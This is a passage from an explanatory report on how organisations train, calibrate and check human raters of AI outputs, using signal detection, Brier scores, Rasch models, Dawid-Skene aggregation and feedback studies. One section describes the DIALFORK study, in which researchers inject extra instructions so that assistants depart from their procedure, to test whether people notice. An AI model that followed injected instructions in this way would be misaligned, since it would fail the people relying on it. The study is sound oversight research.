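On a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound items, these raters have the same accuracy. In ordinary work with few faults, the lenient rater scores much higher, despite missing three times as many of the faults. Accuracy on test items therefore applies to ordinary work only if the mix of faulty and sound outputs is similar, or if the organisation recalculates it from $H$ and $F$. Both of these raters might only need to move their thresholds, but a rater with a low $d'$ has trouble distinguishing faulty outputs from sound ones and needs a different remedy.

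*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why it is useful to separate sensitivity from criterion. Its training session contained 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which could have just taught trainees to answer "AI" more often. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the small shift in their criterion was within what chance could produce.

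The formulas assume that evidence varies equally for faulty and sound outputs. They also fail when a rater catches every fault or raises no false alarms, because $z$ is then infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count.

### Confidence

If raters state how sure they are, an organisation can send their doubtful judgements to somebody else. This works only if their confidence means something. The Brier score measures it by comparing each stated probability $p_i$ of being right with the result $o_i$, which is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one:

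$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Answering "50 per cent" every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a rater makes 20 judgements between pairs of answers, and claims 90 per cent confidence in ten of them and 60 per cent in the rest. Seven of the first ten turn out to be right, and six of the others. The Brier score is

$$\frac{7(0.1)^2 + 3(0.9)^2 + 6(0.4)^2 + 4(0.6)^2}{20} = 0.245,$$

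which is hardly better than answering "50 per cent" throughout. Half of the total comes from the three confident mistakes.

A confidence calibration curve plots the share of judgements that were right against the confidence stated, which shows the confidence levels at which a rater is over- or underconfident. A perfectly calibrated rater's points lie on the diagonal. This rater has one point on the diagonal, at 60 per cent, and one well below it, because only 70 per cent of the judgements made with 90 per cent confidence were right. If the rater had stated 70 per cent confidence for those judgements, the Brier score would have been 0.225. Ten judgements per point are too few to be sure that the gap is real.

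Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without being useful. A rater who is right on 13 of 20 items and reports 65 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.23, but gives no clue which seven are wrong. The first rater, who used 90 and 60 per cent, was at least slightly more likely to be right when more confident.

A five-point confidence scale like the one Shi and colleagues used doesn't give probabilities, so it has no Brier score unless somebody assigns a percentage to each point. Researchers can still check whether accuracy rises from one point to the next. UK AISI's idea of giving less weight to raters with misleading confidence would need at least that check.

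### Separating severity from quality

When different raters score different outputs, an output's average score depends partly on who happened to judge it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, offers a way to adjust for this. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, makes the probability of a correct answer depend on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model adds raters. For output $n$, quality criterion $i$ and rater $j$, it ties the odds of a score of $k$ over a score of $k-1$ to

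$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is how reluctant the rater is to take that step up the scale. Suppose an output has a quality of 1 and the criterion and step terms are both 0. A rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between a 4 and a 5 will give the 5 about 73 per cent of the time. If the rater's severity is 1, this falls to 50 per cent.

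The model estimates all of these quantities together, which is possible only if the raters' work overlaps. If one rater scores only system X and another only system Y, low scores for Y could mean a bad system or a harsh rater. Even with plenty of overlap, the model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If everybody is too lenient, the model will still put the average rater at zero, and the estimates will not show the leniency. Using reference answers to set the quality values of some outputs would provide a zero point that does not depend on the average rater.

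In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to OpenAI's published ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and language models, for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Where two raters had scored the same summary, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. Most raters were about average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to give scores near the middle of the seven-point scale.

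The adjustment changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two human-feedback models took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. The raters who had scored the leading model, including Rater 10, were unusually severe.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading, which may be right, but the evidence isn't strong. Many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so some of the change in the ranking could come from the method. The researchers also had no reference answers to check whether the new order was more accurate. They call the work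 a proof of concept.

The disagreement left over after such an adjustment can also be useful. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings by 17 AI judges. They looked for ratings that were far from what each model predicted. These were most common for coherence among people and for consistency with the source article among AI judges. The two groups' difficult cases were only weakly correlated (0.15), so erratic scores from AI judges are a poor guide to where human raters need help.

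*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of these models also assume that a rater is equally severe towards every output and throughout the job. The second assumption is wrong if the rater's severity drifts.

### Estimating error without reference answers

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, goes further and estimates how often each rater is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible label for each possible true label. For a pass-fail task this comes down to the share of faulty outputs the rater passes and the share of sound outputs the rater fails. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*, describe the calculation, which in outline runs as follows:

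1. Start with provisional answers, for instance the majority verdict on each output.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers to estimate the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters who now look reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose the method has estimated that one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, and that faults are as common as sound outputs. If the first rater fails an output and the others pass it, the probability that it is faulty is

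$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4^2}{0.9 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2} = 0.80.$$

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated product labelling with three raters per item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, against 79.4 per cent for majority voting. The simulated raters missed one class more often than the other, a pattern that Dawid-Skene, unlike majority voting, can learn. Real projects may have too few judgements per rater to estimate each rater's confusion matrix reliably.

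The method requires someone to specify at least one rater who is better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the data otherwise fit equally well if every true label is reversed and every good rater becomes a bad one. The method also assumes that each item has a single true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that, on ratings of chatbot safety, the method treated legitimate minority views as incompetence.

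Its most serious weakness for rating AI outputs is that it assumes raters make mistakes independently, given the true answer. If five independent raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and all five pass an output, the odds that it is sound are 1,024 to 1. If they all make the same mistakes, the other four add no information and the odds are only 4 to 1.

Shared errors can also cause the method to give more weight to the wrong raters. Suppose five raters judge a set of questions like the Nobel one, where the more fluent answer is usually false. Three of them choose the fluent answer each time, and two look the facts up. The provisional answers match the majority's choices, so those three raters look almost perfect, while the two careful raters look unreliable and lose weight in the next round. In the 100-output example at the start of this section, the method likewise could not detect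 the faults in the 15 outputs that both raters wrongly passed.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that when judges' errors are linked in certain ways, methods that assume independence keep making a fixed share of mistakes however many judges there are, even if each judge is better than chance. The paper is about AI judges, but the mathematics also applies to human raters. Modelling the links removes the problem in the paper's examples, where right and wrong answers produce different patterns of agreement. It would not help if raters agreed in exactly the same way when they were all wrong as when they were all right.

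Known answers can break this tie. Jin and colleagues mention Tang and Lease's version of Dawid-Skene, which includes control questions with known answers in the calculation. If the control questions included enough fluent but false answers, the method would detect the three raters' errors on them and give more weight to the two who had checked.

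## Training raters before they start

Reference answers are useful before a rater does any real work, because they show how far the rater's standard is from the intended one. Organisations usually prepare raters in five steps:

1. The rater reads written guidelines that define the task and explain each score or label.
2. The rater studies worked examples, which are outputs with a score and a reason for it.
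3. The rater judges practice items and discusses any differences from the reference answers.
4. The rater takes a qualifying test on new items with reference answers.
5. The organisation admits the rater, gives more training or turns the rater away.

### Two projects from 2025

For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), Rashkin, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 64 people judge the advice that AI models gave on short stories. The researchers had deliberately damaged many of the stories, for example by deleting a sentence. Raters worked through a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories drawn at random from a set that experts had already annotated.

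After admitting raters, the researchers kept checking them. For every batch, they looked at how often each rater agreed with the others, how long the rater spent on each story and how much that time varied. They graded by hand the work of anyone who stood out, threw out the judgements of raters who failed, and had other people rejudge about 360 responses, roughly 6 per cent of the total. Agreement still depended heavily on the question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 on whether the advice was praise or a suggestion, 0.40 on whether the suggestions were correct, and 0.15 on whether a story the model had labelled perfect needed no changes. Rashkin and colleagues think people differ on when a story is good enough. If so, more practice would not have helped much unless raters also had a rule to apply.

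For *MENLO*, a Meta project, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) needed scores for AI responses in 47 language varieties. Their guidelines split broad qualities into parts that a rater could look for. A response with a helpful tone, for instance, had to attempt what the user asked and sound caring. An outside vendor supplied raters, who needed a certificate of fluency and took quizzes on the guidelines. The team also hired one expert rater for each of 43 languages. Both groups then took practice tests on examples the researchers had already scored, and anyone who got below 80 per cent had to retrain. Once the work began, the experts labelled a subset of the responses, and the team compared the vendor raters' labels with the experts' to find misreadings of the guidelines.

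Between a pilot and the full study, the share of rating pairs within one point of each other rose from 75 to 80 per cent. This is weak evidence for the training, since the team had also rewritten the prompts and guidelines and built a new rating tool. Whitehouse and colleagues isolated the effect of the detailed scoring guidelines, but on AI judges rather than human raters. When the judges scored one response at a time, the guidelines raised their average performance by 4.3 points on a 100-point measure that weights all five scores equally. The gain was only about one point when they scored two responses side by side.

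### Learning what each score looks like

Written guidelines leave room for interpretation, as the psychiatrists' different readings of "boundaries" showed. Frame-of-reference training tries to close such gaps with examples. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, describe it as a way of aligning how raters judge quality within each dimension. A typical session runs as follows:

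1. The trainer explains each quality that raters must score and shows what a poor, middling and excellent example looks like.
2. The trainees score new samples on their own.
3. The trainer reveals the reference scores and the reasons for them.
4. The trainees discuss where they differed, then score more samples.

Trainees should probably commit to a score before they see the reference score. Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 clinical examiners and found that they engaged less with a video when they already knew the panel's score, according to a summary by Thampy and colleagues. Some examiners also dismissed the panel's score when they found its justification unconvincing, so the justifications need as much care as the scores.

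An older approach, rater error training, warns raters about common mistakes such as leniency or the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for all the others. A warning alone doesn't tell the rater which scores to change. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 2, 4, 4 and 5, and the first gets a 2 because it contains a false claim. A rater who overlooks the rule about false claims gives 4, 4, 4 and 5. If a trainer tells this rater to be less lenient, the rater may take a point off every score and give 3, 3, 3 and 4, which doubles the average error from half a point to one point. A frame-of-reference session would show the rater that only the first score was wrong.

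That argument rests on a made-up case, and the clinical studies cannot settle it because nearly all of them used frame-of-reference training. Some programmes combine frame-of-reference training with teaching about common rating errors. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), a panel agreed reference scores for 24 videos of anaesthetists handling simulated emergencies. Nine experienced anaesthetists attended a two-day course, where they watched examples of each level of performance and learned about common rating errors. Mentors then worked with them one to one to bring their scores into line with the panel's, which meant within one point on the nine-point behavioural scales. Seven of the nine met that standard, and periodic checks later found no drift.

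Rater training is rarely more thorough than this, but the raters still disagreed a good deal on new videos. The correlation between two raters' scores was 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical performance. In both emergencies handled by one group of eight physicians, one rater's technical scores averaged 1.9 points higher than the other's. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that raters can match the reference on training material and still apply different standards afterwards.

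### Short training for online workers

None of these projects compared trained raters with untrained ones. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, did, using a task that was topical at the time. Online workers read five short texts each and guessed whether a person or GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had written them. The researchers tried three kinds of training, with 390 workers in each group:

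| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Instructions on what to look for and what to ignore | 52% |
| Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation | 55% |
| Three pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written, with the same explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts had a statistically significant effect overall, and their effect was not significant within stories, news or recipes taken separately. The gain seems to reflect better discrimination, not just a greater readiness to answer "machine". Without training, workers judged about 36 per cent of machine-written texts and 35 per cent of human-written ones to be machine-written. After the practice texts, these figures rose to about 50 and 39 per cent, which raises sensitivity ($d'$) from roughly zero to a little under 0.3.

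Workers who had seen the practice texts also commented more on content and less on spelling and style, as the researchers wanted. But the share of their answers marked "definitely" rose from about 50 to 65 per cent, while their accuracy rose by only five points. An organisation that relies on raters' stated confidence should therefore check again after training whether that confidence matches accuracy.

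GPT-3 is several generations old, so these accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The 2026 study that trained intelligence analysts to spot AI-generated images used newer material and found broadly similar results. In both cases people learned to tell where something came from, which is a different skill from judging whether an answer is correct.

### How long the benefit lasts

The larger body of evidence concerns examiners who watch students carry out clinical tasks, such as examining a patient, and score their performance against a marking scheme. Thampy and colleagues found 20 studies of training for these examiners. Like rating AI outputs, this task has written criteria and reference scores, but the examiners are clinicians judging people in their own field, and they can't go back to a live performance after it ends.

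Immediate effects were mixed. In the largest trial, Yeates and colleagues randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 medical schools to a control group or to a 35-minute session with two benchmark videos, explanations and discussion. The session did not improve overall accuracy, but it made scores for a borderline performance more accurate and brought examiners with unusual standards closer to the rest. These secondary results need confirming, but they make sense because most examiners can recognise excellent work without help, so training has more to offer near the pass mark.

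Results are mixed in studies that waited longer after training to test examiners. Weitz and colleagues found no gain in accuracy four days after a 90-minute workshop, although the trained examiners had become stricter. Newble and colleagues found no gain in agreement after two months, but they had not tested the examiners right after training, so the benefit may have faded or may never have existed.

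The review by Thampy and colleagues also counts two studies as showing sustained gains at one month, but only one of them tested retention. Watari and colleagues gave physical therapists two 90-minute online discussions of scored videos, while a control group heard only an explanation of the marking scheme. The trained group was more accurate afterwards and remained so a month later. Therapists who had been accurate from the start did not benefit. In the other study, by Lin and colleagues, nine dental examiners met weekly for a month and then scored the same two videos again. The month was the length of the programme, so the study did not test whether gains lasted after it ended. The review reports this study's improvement in agreement as statistically significant in one place and not significant in another.

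One study of 36 physical therapists provides decent evidence that the effects of frame-of-reference training can last a month. It is also one of the few studies to directly compare discussing scored examples with only explaining the criteria, and discussing examples worked better.

Longer courses were not consistently better. In Newble and colleagues' study, raters agreed no more after two and a half hours of training than after half an hour or none. In another study, scores became more variable after a three-hour workshop. A three-day programme in Tanzania produced steady improvement, but its six raters often marked excellent performances as average. Several other studies also found that training made examiners stricter. The examiners may have been too lenient before, but checking this requires comparing their scores with reference scores. Weitz and colleagues made that comparison and found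 that their examiners had become stricter but not more accurate.

### What a qualifying test can show

A qualifying test measures how well a candidate judged a particular set of items on a particular day. If the set is small, luck matters a lot. With an 80 per cent pass mark like the one in *MENLO*, the chance of passing depends on the length of the test as follows:

| Candidate's true accuracy | Passes a ten-item test | Passes a fifty-item test |
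|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Letting candidates retake a short test weakens it further. A candidate with 70 per cent accuracy who learns nothing from retraining has a 62 per cent chance of passing at least one of two ten-item tests.

Test scores also overstate the accuracy of people who pass. If every candidate is right 80 per cent of the time, those who pass the ten-item test will average 87 per cent on it, because the unlucky ones failed. Their accuracy at work will still be 80 per cent, and a manager might conclude that they have stopped trying even though nothing about them has changed.

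Raters can also put in less effort once they have passed the test. Candidates know that the job depends on the test, so they have more reason to look up who shared the Nobel Prize for penicillin than they will on their four-hundredth item, with a time limit and no obvious sign that anyone is checking. A pass shows that a rater can find the error when it matters to them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, crowd workers passed a qualification task and still made many wrong annotations, although it is unclear whether they lacked skill or effort.

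The test may also cover a narrower range of outputs than the job. The practice tests in *MENLO* used English examples, even for people who would be rating Bengali or Czech. Such a test can show whether a rater understands the scoring rules, but the project needed separate checks of the rater's Bengali. Similarly, a test with only clearly good and clearly bad outputs doesn't measure how well a rater scores borderline ones. In one of the clinical studies, examiners scored excellent performances more accurately than borderline ones.

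New models can make an old test misleading. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, untrained workers correctly judged whether a story was written by a human or a machine 62 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 48 per cent of the time when it was GPT-3. Many of them looked for bad grammar, which GPT-3 rarely produced. A rater who qualified on GPT-2's stories could be just as skilled and careful with GPT-3's and still be guessing, so the organisation needs new test items whenever the outputs change.

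## What feedback teaches a rater

The workers who looked for bad grammar in GPT-3's stories had no way to discover that this no longer helped. Telling them after each story whether they had guessed right might have been enough to make them stop. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 2025) tried this kind of feedback with Czech readers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

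### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

Each of 254 native speakers saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same text. Its human author wrote one, and GPT-4o wrote the other after being given the preceding 500 words and told to keep the style. Readers said which passage was easier to read and which one a person had written, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

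The researchers randomly split the readers into two groups. After each pair, one group saw who had written each passage, whether their own answer was right, and their success rate. The other group saw their results only at the end. Neither group got explanations, so this was outcome feedback.

Readers with feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time and readers without it 55.4 per cent. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5 per cent per trial, enough to raise a reader's chance of being right from 55 per cent on one pair to about 74 per cent sixteen trials later. Readers without feedback showed no significant trend. The improvement was uneven, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half.

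Readers who got feedback learned, in part, to rely less on how easy a passage was to read. Both groups found the machine's passage easier in about 70 per cent of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the easier one. Finding the human passage easier multiplied the odds of a right answer by 7.9 without feedback and by 3.4 with it, so feedback weakened the assumption but did not remove it. Always choosing the harder passage as the human one would have been right in about 70 per cent of pairs, which is better than either group's average.

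Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, but without feedback the most confident answers were the least accurate, and at the top of the scale they were worse than guessing. That pattern disappeared with feedback. Milička and colleagues also describe the feedback group as confident mainly when they were right, but their statistical model only weakly supports this, because the link between confidence and accuracy in that group was not significant.

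Readers in the study received feedback until the last pair, so the results cannot show whether they would have stayed accurate without it.

As in the GPT-3 experiment, readers were judging where a text came from, not how good it was. The source of each passage was known for certain, so every correction was accurate. All the machine's passages came from one model with one prompt, at a setting that minimises variety, which probably made its habits easier to learn. In the machine's passage from the paper's sample trial, a mushroom expert lists the things he loves about mushrooms, one after another. A reader who gets that pair wrong can look out for repetition in the next one. False claims about penicillin and tax law have much less in common, so correcting a rater on one would probably help less with the other.

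### Finding a fault and rejecting a false alarm

A second study is closer to ordinary rating work, but its results are less encouraging. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act out service conversations, such as booking a hotel. They replayed each conversation and, at a chosen turn, gave the assistant an extra instruction that made it depart from its procedure, for example by skipping steps or pursuing a different goal. To check that people could notice these faults, they asked 30 volunteers to judge 428 conversations.

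The volunteers had the correct procedure on screen throughout. They first rated how well the assistant had followed it. Then they read a description of an extra instruction, said whether the assistant had carried it out and, if so, clicked on the turn where this began. In every sound conversation and about a fifth of the faulty ones, the assistant had never been given the instruction described. Afterwards the volunteers saw the real instruction and the turn where the researchers had added it, next to their own answer but without a score.

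Burdisso and colleagues divided each volunteer's work into thirds:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed the start of the fault within one turn | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Confirmed a true description | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| Confirmed a false description | 33% | 22% | 17% |

The volunteers got no better at locating faults, but they confirmed fewer false descriptions. Burdisso and colleagues suggest that the volunteers became more careful. Greater caution alone would also have made them reject more true descriptions, but it did not. If confirmed true descriptions count as hits and confirmed false ones as false alarms, sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.85 in the first and middle thirds and 2.7 in the last.

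Every volunteer received feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The paper gives no significance test for the change, and the make-up of the sample suggests that each third contained only 50 or 60 false descriptions. With so few, chance could produce a fall from 33 to 17 per cent, though that is unlikely.

The Czech readers improved at their task, but these volunteers did not improve at locating faults. The volunteers averaged 17 or 18 judgements each, about as many as the Czech readers, so the amount of practice does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Czech readers started near chance with a mistaken belief, while the volunteers started with the right procedure in front of them and already did well. Nearly all the volunteers' misplaced clicks were also late, and feedback could not correct some of these errors. An added instruction sometimes took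 a turn or two to have any visible effect, and showing volunteers the exact turn afterwards could not help them see a fault before it appeared.

The faults also varied more than GPT-4o's style did, so a lesson from one conversation was less likely to apply to the next. Rejecting false descriptions may have been easier to learn because the same lesson, that the description might be wrong, applied every time. The Czech readers, unlike the volunteers, also saw a success rate. The two studies differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

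### What "wrong" leaves open

Suppose a rater chooses the answer that credits Fleming alone and is told only that this was wrong. The rater might conclude that short answers are better, that a confident tone is a bad sign, that prize-winners are worth looking up, or that whoever set the reference answer likes modest prose. All four conclusions fit the feedback, but only the one about looking up prize-winners would help much with the next question.

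Psychologists study a version of this problem called cue probability learning, in which people learn to predict an outcome from clues that are only sometimes right. It is an old subject, and a bibliography from the Brunswik Society (2022) lists 315 publications on it. The difficulty is easy to see with two clues. Say a rater is choosing between two answers and notices which one cites a source for its main claim and which one reads more smoothly. Over 100 items, these clues point to the better answer as follows:

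| Clue that points to the better answer | Items |
|---|---|
| Both | 45 |
| Only the source | 30 |
| Only the smoother prose | 15 |
| Neither | 10 |

Always following the source gives 75 right answers, and always following the smoother prose gives 60. The rater does not know this and has to work it out from the feedback. Only the 45 items on which the two clues conflict can help, because on the others the rater would make the same choice either way. Following the smoother prose is right on a third of those 45. A batch of 20 items will contain about nine conflicts, and with nine, about one rater in seven will see the smoother prose turn out right more often than the source.

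Changing approach after every correction can make a rater less accurate. Suppose a rater uses one clue until it fails, then switches to the other until that fails, and so on. In the long run this rater will follow the source on 62 per cent of items and be right on 69 per cent. A rater who always followed the source and ignored feedback would be right on 75 per cent.

Explanatory feedback avoids this. Telling the rater to "go by the source, not the prose" would take them to 75 per cent at once. A more specific explanation, such as "the cited page does not contain this claim", could do better, because it directs the rater to a check that neither clue includes. A stated reason also gives the rater something to challenge if the reference answer is wrong.

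The arithmetic is a good argument for explanations, but there is little direct evidence from raters of AI outputs. Clark and colleagues' practice texts with explanations raised accuracy by five points. The Czech readers gained more without explanations, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Clark's workers saw three examples, while the Czech readers got feedback on every pair. The studies also used different languages and models. The Czech result shows that people can learn something from outcome feedback alone when a clue is strong and stays the same.

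More detailed feedback isn't reliably better either. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), the organisational psychology researchers Kluger and DeNisi discuss an old theory that more specific feedback helps more. Some of the data contradict it, and a revised version, in which moderate detail works best, has not had consistent support. They also mention that feedback can harm learning to make judgements, citing a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor. An explanation is probably most useful when it names something the rater can check next time.

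### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback can also harm performance without teaching anyone the wrong clue. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not, on tasks that ranged far beyond rating. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66 per cent of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

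Random variation between studies could not explain this, and neither could whether the feedback was positive or negative, since both kinds had similar effects on average. An evidence review by CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, cites a larger average effect of 0.73 from John Hattie's synthesis of 23 meta-analyses, but it also reports that effects vary widely.

Some of the failures involved feedback much like the kind raters get. Kluger and DeNisi describe a mechanical device, reported by Pressey in 1950, that showed students at once whether each multiple-choice answer was right. It improved learning in most cases but made it worse in some, including Russian vocabulary. They also criticise an influential 1956 review for treating the fact that people like feedback as evidence that it works. An organisation could make the same mistake by judging its feedback on whether raters say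 they found it helpful.

Their explanation is mostly about attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones they notice. Feedback about the task leads them to work on the task, but if feedback draws their attention to themselves, they start to think about their reputation or ability, which uses up concentration and can be upsetting. This should do the most harm on complex tasks, where people have no concentration to spare.

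Several patterns in the data fit the theory. Feedback helped less when it contained praise or harsh criticism. It helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most needed help tended to gain the least. Setting a goal beforehand also made feedback more effective. These patterns come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and Kluger and DeNisi call the theory preliminary. The theory mainly concerns motivation, and they leave aside how feedback affects learning.

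According to the theory, telling a rater "you missed a false date in the second paragraph" should work better than "you rank 41st out of 60". Judging a long technical answer is a complex task, and a new rater just told they are near the bottom may worry about their job while judging the next answer. The Czech readers improved despite seeing a success rate, so a score does not always do harm. But choosing between two short passages is a fairly simple task, and most of the readers had nothing at stake.

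Feedback may also affect parts of a task differently. In an experiment that Kluger and DeNisi cite, people had to pick the odd one out of three lights and press it. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands faster but took slightly longer to start moving, although the delay was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test feedback, but a similar trade-off among raters, such as catching more faults while raising more false alarms, could leave overall accuracy unchanged. An organisation that tests its feedback, as Kluger and DeNisi recommend, should therefore record hits and false alarms separately. It also needs a comparison group of raters who get no feedback. Otherwise it will struggle, as Burdisso and colleagues did, to separate the effects of feedback from those of practice.

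### Learning how sure to be

In the two-clue example, a rater who follows the source is right on 82 per cent of items when the smoother prose points to the same answer, and on 67 per cent when it doesn't. The rater makes the same choice in both cases but should be more confident in the first. Learning how confident to be is a separate task from learning to choose the better answer, and a single result barely helps with it, because a rater who is correctly 82 per cent confident will still be wrong on about 18 per cent of items.

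A summary of many judgements works better. The earlier rater who claimed 90 per cent confidence on ten items and got seven right may just have been unlucky, since a rater who really is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 7 per cent chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten. Bad luck would not plausibly explain 28 right out of 40. A calibration curve is more useful feedback than a Brier score because it shows the rater which confidence levels are wrong.

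Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested intensive calibration training. In their first experiment, participants completed 11 sessions, each with 200 probability assessments followed by comprehensive feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

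That should help keep the cost of training down. It fits the Czech results, where feedback on 17 pairs was enough to stop the most confident readers from being the least accurate. But the two studies measured different things. The Czech readers rated their confidence on a seven-point scale instead of giving probabilities, and their average confidence was no lower with feedback than without. Their confidence may have become less misleading partly because they were choosing better, rather than because they had learned when to doubt themselves.

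The improvement transferred less consistently to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related probability tasks and none on two others, and they could not explain the difference. A rater who has learned to give sensible confidence ratings for historical facts may therefore still be overconfident about computer code. If an organisation uses confidence to decide which judgements need a second opinion, it should test whether raters' confidence matches their accuracy on each kind of output.

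Some raters may not need the training. About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training. A first batch of test items with confidence ratings would identify such raters. For everyone else, the results of that batch could serve as the first round of feedback, when nearly all the participants' learning took place.

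## How raters drift and how drift is detected

A rater's results on a first batch of test items can stop reflecting their current accuracy. Raters rarely notice their own drift, and their scores may still look reasonable. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, describe how raters can unintentionally redefine the scoring rules. Raters may also become harsher, tire, or stop using the ends of the scale, and each of these changes shows up differently in the data.

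### Four kinds of change

Suppose a rater scores six answers for helpfulness from 1 to 7 and matches the reference scores exactly. Answers A, C and E are long and the others are short. Some months later the rater scores the same six answers again. Four possible results are:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | |
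| More severe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Narrower scale | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Less accurate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
| New meaning | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |

A rater might become more severe after a complaint about lenient scores, or after getting used to better answers. If every score drops by a point, the ranking stays the same, so the drift changes the mean but not the correlation.

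Caution can lead raters to use a narrower range of scores. If managers question anyone whose scores are far from the reference, a 4 on a seven-point scale is a safe choice because it can never be more than three points out. Raters then score poor answers too high and good ones too low, which shrinks the spread of scores without changing the mean.

Tiredness, boredom or unfamiliar material can make a rater less accurate. The errors then go in both directions, so the correlation between the rater's scores and the known answers falls. In a pass-fail task, sensitivity ($d'$) would fall, whereas a change in severity would move the criterion ($c$).

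In the last row, the rater has started to treat length as part of helpfulness, perhaps after reading many answers that were too short to be useful. The rater now adds a point to every long answer and takes a point from every short one. The mean and range are the same as for the less accurate rater, and the correlations are similar, so an organisation could easily mistake one rater's problem for the other's unless it sorts the errors by type of answer. The difference matters because a break might help a tired rater but not one who has misunderstood "helpful".

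### Losing accuracy within a session

Raters' accuracy can fall even on a simple task. CIFAR-10H is a collection of human labels for 10,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. Each of 2,571 online workers labelled 200 pictures, with ten attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100, and found 18 workers whose accuracy had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

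That is only 0.7 per cent of the workers, and chance may explain a few of the 18 cases. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 95 per cent, which is about the average, chance would produce only one or two falls of this size. Less accurate workers vary more, so chance could account for a few others, but it can't plausibly explain the worst cases. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15 per cent accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures didn't cause these falls.

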